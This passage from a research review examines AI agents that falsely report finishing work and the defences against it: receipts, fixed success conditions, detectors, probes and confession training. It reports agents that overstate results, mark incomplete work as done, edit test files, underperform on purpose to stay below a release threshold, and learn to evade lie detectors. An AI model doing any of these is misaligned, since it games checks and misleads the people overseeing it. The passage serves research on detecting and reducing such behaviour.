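Many false reports include accurate information. The agent that announced "Done" after uploading its work to the wrong place had passed 225 tests, and a report of the tests alone would have been accurate. Yang and colleagues therefore propose that an agent claiming to have finished should state which version of the work it means, the conditions under which it checked the work, the record that supports the claim, and anything it has not checked. For example, they rewrite the report on the plugin that hung so that it states that the plugin started in 19 milliseconds with a stand-in for the real program, and that startup with the real program remains to be checked.

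Naming the version would have revealed the problem with another claim in their collection. An agent reported that a repair was "already on" a pull request, but the project had merged that request more than an hour before the agent made the repair. Yang and colleagues also want the files that agents leave for later sessions to list pending checks separately from finished work, so that the next agent doesn't mistake one for the other.

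These methods depend on the agent admitting what it has not checked, and language models are poor at expressing doubt in words. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured how often models hedged their answers without being asked. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge. Unhedged answers were wrong 40.2% of the time, compared with about 44% for all answers, so the lack of a hedge was almost no evidence that an answer was correct. When a question lacked information that the answer depended on, the models noted the gap or stated an assumption in only 27 of 471 answers.

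A record that the agent cannot write itself is stronger evidence than the agent's own report. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system of such records. When a model asks to use a tool, the surrounding software runs the tool and writes a receipt containing the tool's name, the time, the number of results, the main facts in the output, and digital fingerprints of the input and output. The software signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees, so the model cannot forge one. The model then tags each claim in its answer with the supporting receipt and the type of claim, such as a direct result, an inference, or a statement that a search found nothing. If the model reports five emails and the receipt records three, a program flags the claim. The user sees the answer with a label such as "Fully Verified" or "Unreliable".

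Basu tested the system on 1,800 prepared answers in four languages, inserting an error into two-thirds of them. It caught 91% of the errors and flagged 4% of the clean answers. The best other approach caught 68% of the errors. The 91% may be slightly high, because the six types of error were equally common and their detection rates average only 87%. Claims labeled "Fully Verified" were correct 98.7% of the time.

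Basu acknowledges that real errors may be subtler than inserted ones. Most of the unfaithful claims that Yang and colleagues classified overstated what the work had achieved, and a receipt does little to prevent that. Receipts prove which tools ran and what they returned, but somebody still has to judge whether those results show that the task is finished. The agent that uploaded its work to the wrong place would have had valid receipts for the tests and the upload, and the agent that accepted a forged confirmation from an online shop would have had a valid receipt for that confirmation.

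Yang and colleagues state that the effect of their format on readers' decisions remains untested, and Basu's experiment had no users. Basu also warns that the labels could create a false sense of security. Evidence helps only readers who look at it, and several of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed only skimmed the agent's summary.

### Checking the result against a condition fixed in advance

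Before an agent starts, someone can write down what must be true when it finishes, and a program can test this afterwards. For an airline refund, the condition might be that the customer's account shows a payment of $686. If the check passes every success and a share *m* of failures, the probability that a task which passes is really finished is *p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*m*]. This is the formula for the value of "done" with *m* in place of the false-success rate, so the result no longer depends on how honestly the agent reports failure. If the check misses one failure in ten, 99.5% of the tasks that pass are really finished, even for Agent A, which never admits failure.

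The condition has to cover the whole task, because an agent may otherwise treat the part it finished as the whole. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) describes a test in which an agent must match customers' orders with delivery records. In one run, the agent matched three orders but marked all six as complete. A score based on the marks gave it full credit, while a score based on the entries gave it half. An agent could also leave out some orders and report accurately on the rest, and a person or program that read only the report would have little evidence of the omission. The test's hidden checking program would still catch it, because the program has a fixed list of required orders that the agent cannot change.

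Agents sometimes interfere with the check itself. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, reports that agents edited the test files in 2.4% to 19.4% of cases before the researchers added defences. The researchers now withhold the tests until grading and undo any edits to them. They also found that in 2.5% of cases the grading program itself applied the correct repair, so its verdict did not depend on the agent's work.

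Computer-checked proofs are the extreme case of this method. In September 2026 Anthropic published one for Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Dozens of agents running its model Claude wrote the proof in 11 days in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. The proof is 13 million lines long, and nobody has to read it to know that it is correct. When the mathematician Andrew Wiles presented an earlier proof in 1993, reviewers took two months to find a serious gap, and Wiles took another year to repair it.

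According to Anthropic's technical report, the only Lean code people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents wrote the intermediate statements and checked one another's. In most projects, such checks would be weak evidence of correctness, since copies of one model may share a misunderstanding. Here, a badly chosen intermediate statement could waste the agents' time, but it could not make Lean's kernel, the small program that checks the steps, accept a false conclusion.

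Readers of the proof can therefore ignore how the agents worked, but they have to trust the kernel, the axioms (the assumptions from which the proof starts) and the exact statement. Anthropic reported that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. It also confirmed, using a comparator program, that the statement matches the one in Mathlib, Lean's main community library.

The axioms matter because Lean can mark a proof as correct when it depends on more than the usual ones. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, presents a very short bogus proof that Lean displayed with the usual blue check marks. The proof exploited an inconsistency in how Lean handles a request for a piece of text at an impossibly distant position. By Lean's logical definition the result is empty, but Lean's compiled code returned the whole text. The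 bogus proof combined the two results to show that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement follows.

The bogus proof relied on an extra axiom that makes Lean accept the results of compiled code, so the kernel was not at fault. The axiom appears when a user asks Lean to list the axioms a proof uses, but anyone who looked only at the check marks received a false all clear. Lean's developers fixed the fault within five days of the report.

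The statement needs protection too. For high-risk cases, Lean's reference manual recommends writing it in a trusted environment, so that a malicious proof cannot change how Lean interprets it. According to Lean's documentation for the comparator, a pass then guarantees that the proof establishes that statement, uses only permitted axioms and is accepted by the kernel. The guarantee assumes that the kernel is correct. If users add a second, separately written kernel, only one of the two has to be correct.

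Epoch AI tests models on open mathematical conjectures by stating each one in Lean and requiring a proof of it or of its negation. This works for any problem that someone can state formally, but few tasks have goals that simple to state, and nobody can formally state the goal of making an app more pleasant to use. If a formal statement leaves out part of what the user wanted, the task will be unfinished even if the proof is correct.

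None of these sources compares the decisions of people who see what an independent check found with the decisions of people who see only a report. The nearest evidence is Advani's finding that agents rarely falsely reported success to telephone customers who could see whether the phone worked, but those customers were simulated.

### Detectors that search for false claims

A detector can look for signs that a report is false even when nobody has set a condition in advance. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which gives the model GPT-6 Astra a report, the agent's log up to that point, and guidance on the kinds of unfaithful claim they had found. The model picks out the checkable claims and compares each with the log. The researchers tested FaithDetector on 2,356 claims from 409 real reports. Their published percentages imply the following counts.

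| | Unfaithful claims | Faithful claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 421 | 42 | 463 |
| No flag | 63 | 1,830 | 1,893 |
| Total | 484 | 1,872 | 2,356 |

The detector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its flags were right. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of its flags were right.

The detector missed 13% of the unfaithful claims, but of the 1,893 claims it did not flag, only 63 were unfaithful, or one in 30. Among all claims, flagged or not, about one in five was unfaithful. The one-in-30 rate applies only where unfaithful claims are about as common as in this sample. If half of all claims were unfaithful, which is possible on work that is too hard for the agent, 12% of unflagged claims would be unfaithful.

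Readers usually accept or reject a whole report, and these reports contained almost six claims on average. Of the 162 sampled reports with unfaithful claims, 62 contained exactly one. If the detector misses claims independently of each other, about nine of the 162 would receive no flags. About 240 of the 273 reports without unfaithful claims would also receive none, and the rest would be flagged by mistake. An unflagged report would then contain an unfaithful claim about 4% of the time, compared with 37% for all reports. If the detector instead tends to miss all the unfaithful claims in a report or none of them, the figure is closer to 8%.

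Yang and colleagues scored only whether the detector raised an alarm, so a missing flag can also mean that it never examined the claim. They judged the claims themselves before testing the detector, and acknowledge that their judgements may share some of its errors. If they and the detector both wrongly accepted a claim, the detector's silence would be counted as correct.

Advani tested simpler detectors that learn from examples which words or actions tend to accompany false success. They were scored by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. On tau2-bench, the customer-service test, a classifier that used words and word pairs scored 0.83. None of the five AI models acting as judges scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. On AppWorld,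 a classifier that used only the sequence of app calls scored 0.95, and the best judge scored 0.54.

Confident closing language misled the judges on tau2-bench. That language was absent on AppWorld, where the judges instead took long, complex sequences of actions as evidence that the agent had done the work. A classifier trained on the true outcomes can learn which actions suggest failure, for example that an agent probably failed if it only looked things up before reporting success.

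Advani also reports that when each method flags 10% of runs for human review, the classifier catches 72% of false successes and the best judge 13%. This comparison exaggerates the gap because the test sets differed. The classifier's figures imply that about 7% of the runs in its test set were false successes, while nearly half were in the set used to test the judges. Flagging 10% of that second set could catch at most about a fifth of its false successes, however good the judge. AUROC is a better comparison because it does not depend on how common false successes are, and the classifier's AUROC is still clearly higher.

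At that setting, half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and about 2% of unflagged runs were false successes, compared with 7% of all runs. The classifier also does worse on kinds of tasks it wasn't trained on. It scored only about 0.69 when trained on airline tasks and tested on shop tasks, or the reverse, although 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised this to between 0.79 and 0.83. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, both the classifier and the judges changed their verdict in 20% to 25% of cases.

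Advani concludes that companies should not rely mainly on AI judges to find false success. The judges were models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now several generations old. *Hacking or Just Failing?* found that a more capable monitor was better at distinguishing cheating from honest failure. FaithDetector, also an AI judge, performed well when it used a newer model and was told to compare one claim at a time with the log. Advani's objection is still plausible for judges that read a whole run and give an overall impression.

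A third kind of detector reads the model's internal states, the numbers it computes while working. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, recorded these in 3,210 runs by three small open models, using the blocked tasks that Guo and colleagues had designed along with similar tasks that the models could complete. They then trained a probe, a simple statistical model, on the states at the first step, the most recent steps and the current one to estimate whether the final report would overstate the work. The probe scored between 0.91 and 0.93 on the same scale, compared with 0.83 to 0.84 for the best AI judge for each model.

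The probe can raise an alarm while the agent is still working, because the estimated risk was already higher in the middle of runs that ended in a false report. Xu and colleagues made the agent stop and review its evidence whenever the risk passed a threshold. When the prompt urged agents not to give up, this reduced false reports from 58% to 18% of runs for one model and from 81% to 20% for another. Asking the agents to be honest about failures, without the probe, reduced the rates to 38% and 33%, and combining the two methods reduced them to 14% and 10%.

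All the runs with false reports came from blocked tasks, so part of the probe's score may come from detecting blocked tasks rather than false reports. The comparison did not use the strongest judges available. Using a probe also requires access to a model's internal states, which users of most commercial agents don't have.

Advani, Yang and Xu and their colleagues all tested their detectors without human readers. This matters because readers in the breast-screening experiments recalled fewer of the cancers that the software had left unmarked. If a careful developer would catch half of an agent's false claims unaided, the same care with FaithDetector would raise the share to about 93%. The share would still be 87% if the developer stopped reading unflagged claims. But if the detector caught only 40%, a developer who stopped reading unflagged claims would catch fewer false claims than with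 no detector. Frequent false alarms can also make people slower to respond and less willing to rely on the absence of an alarm.

### Training agents to report truthfully

Yang and colleagues suggest scoring the report separately from the task, because a single score for the whole attempt can penalize an agent for admitting a gap. They would give the grader three reports of the same work, one accurate, one overstated and one overcautious. All three should earn the same credit for the task, but only the accurate one should earn full credit for reporting. The grader also has to see what the agent did. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) explains that a reward based on a logged summary can credit work that never took place.

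OpenAI tested a version of this separation in *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) by training a version of GPT-5 to write a second output, a *confession*, after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate grader scores only the confession's honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats and admits it therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and receives another for the admission.

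The grader can still make mistakes, so the model might learn to fool it in the confession as well. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honest confessions will usually earn more reward. Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance, so the trick is the better choice for the main answer. Even if a false confession also had a 50% chance of fooling its grader, an honest one would earn more if the grader confirmed it more than half the time. An honest confession should be easy to confirm, because the model only has to point to the trick.

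An experiment with a weak grader supports the argument. The model had to write sentences of exact lengths, and the grader was bad at counting words. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words, and the grader became less accurate at judging the answers. An equally weak grader judged the model's confessions, yet they became more accurate during training. By the end of training, the model admitted nearly every failure to meet the length requirements.

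In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, whereas the false-success rate is a share of failures, so the 4.4% cannot be used as *f* in the formula for the value of "done" unless we also know how often the model broke its instructions. If it broke them in 40% of cases, it failed to confess to 11% of its violations. If it broke them in only 10%, it failed to confess to 44%.

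Most of the missed confessions came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. Confessions therefore work better against concealment than against carelessness, but failure to check probably explains many of the false successes that Advani counted. Barak and colleagues add that a model may confess honestly to problems the developers ask about but not to those they did not think to ask about. In a test of deliberate underperformance, the trained model often admitted giving wrong answers but did not explain that it was trying to stay below a score that would have stopped its release.

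Models can also confess to things they have not done, as Replit's agent did when it reported that the deleted data could not be restored. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about behaviours that nobody had trained them to have, such as inventing citations. Llama 3.3 admitted to four of these on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on no more than 2.5%. False confessions are less dangerous than false denials, but they waste time and make real confessions less informative.

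Confession training might also reduce a model's skill, because it changes the same model that does the work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training an add-on to report honestly and keeping it inactive while the model produces its main answer.

Developers can use a detector to score an agent's reports during training, but training against an imperfect detector may teach the model to evade it. Suppose an honest admission scores 0, an undetected false claim scores 1, and a detected one loses *k* points. If the detector catches a share *d* of false claims, lying has the higher expected score when *k* is less than (1 − *d*)/*d*. FaithDetector catches 87%, so any penalty above 0.15 makes honesty the better choice. But the 87% was measured on reports by agents that had not been trained against the detector. Training reinforces the styles of false claim that the detector misses,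 and if the model finds one that the detector catches only 30% of the time, the penalty has to exceed 2.3.

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) found in an experiment that training a model with a lie detector can teach it to evade the detector. When the model generated its own answers and learned from their scores, the results depended sharply on how many lies the detector caught. If it caught less than about 70%, the trained model gave deceptive answers to the great majority of queries, and almost all of these answers evaded the detector. When the model learned from fixed pairs of better and worse answers, deception increased much less, perhaps because the model had less opportunity to explore.

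*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains in theory when a grader's mistakes matter. If the mistakes are random, a model may still do best by giving the answer it considers most likely to be true, but it may do better by exploiting mistakes it can predict. The 70% threshold comes from one experiment, but the theory suggests that developers should worry less about how many errors a detector makes than about whether the model can learn to predict them. Keeping one detector out of training would give developers a way to notice when the model has learned to exploit the others.

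Raising the penalty for false claims creates the opposite problem. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trains models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. A model that maximises this reward should answer only when its confidence exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for λ = 1 and 99% for λ = 100. With λ = 100, Agent A would never report success if it knew only that it completes 95% of its tasks. Its reports would contain no false claims, but the user would have to check everything.

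Models can also learn to hedge to get a higher score from the grader. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), on training models to describe images, limits the use of phrases like "X or Y" that are written so that one of the two is bound to be right. Each caption may contain a few such phrases (longer captions are allowed more), and each one beyond the limit reduces the reward. The limit is meant to discourage systematic hedging while still allowing natural uncertainty.

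Yang and colleagues want feedback on agents' reports to name the faulty claim and the record that contradicts it. One agent reported adding a tooltip, a short pop-up explanation, in seven places, but one button did not have it. A good correction flags the button and keeps the places the agent did update. Withdrawing the whole claim would remove the error but also hide real progress.

Researchers have not yet tested whether such feedback makes agents more truthful without reducing how much work they finish. OpenAI's two accounts of confessions include no test of how people act on them. Testing how people respond would be particularly useful for hedged reports, because a reader who finds the same caveat in every report cannot tell which ones to check.
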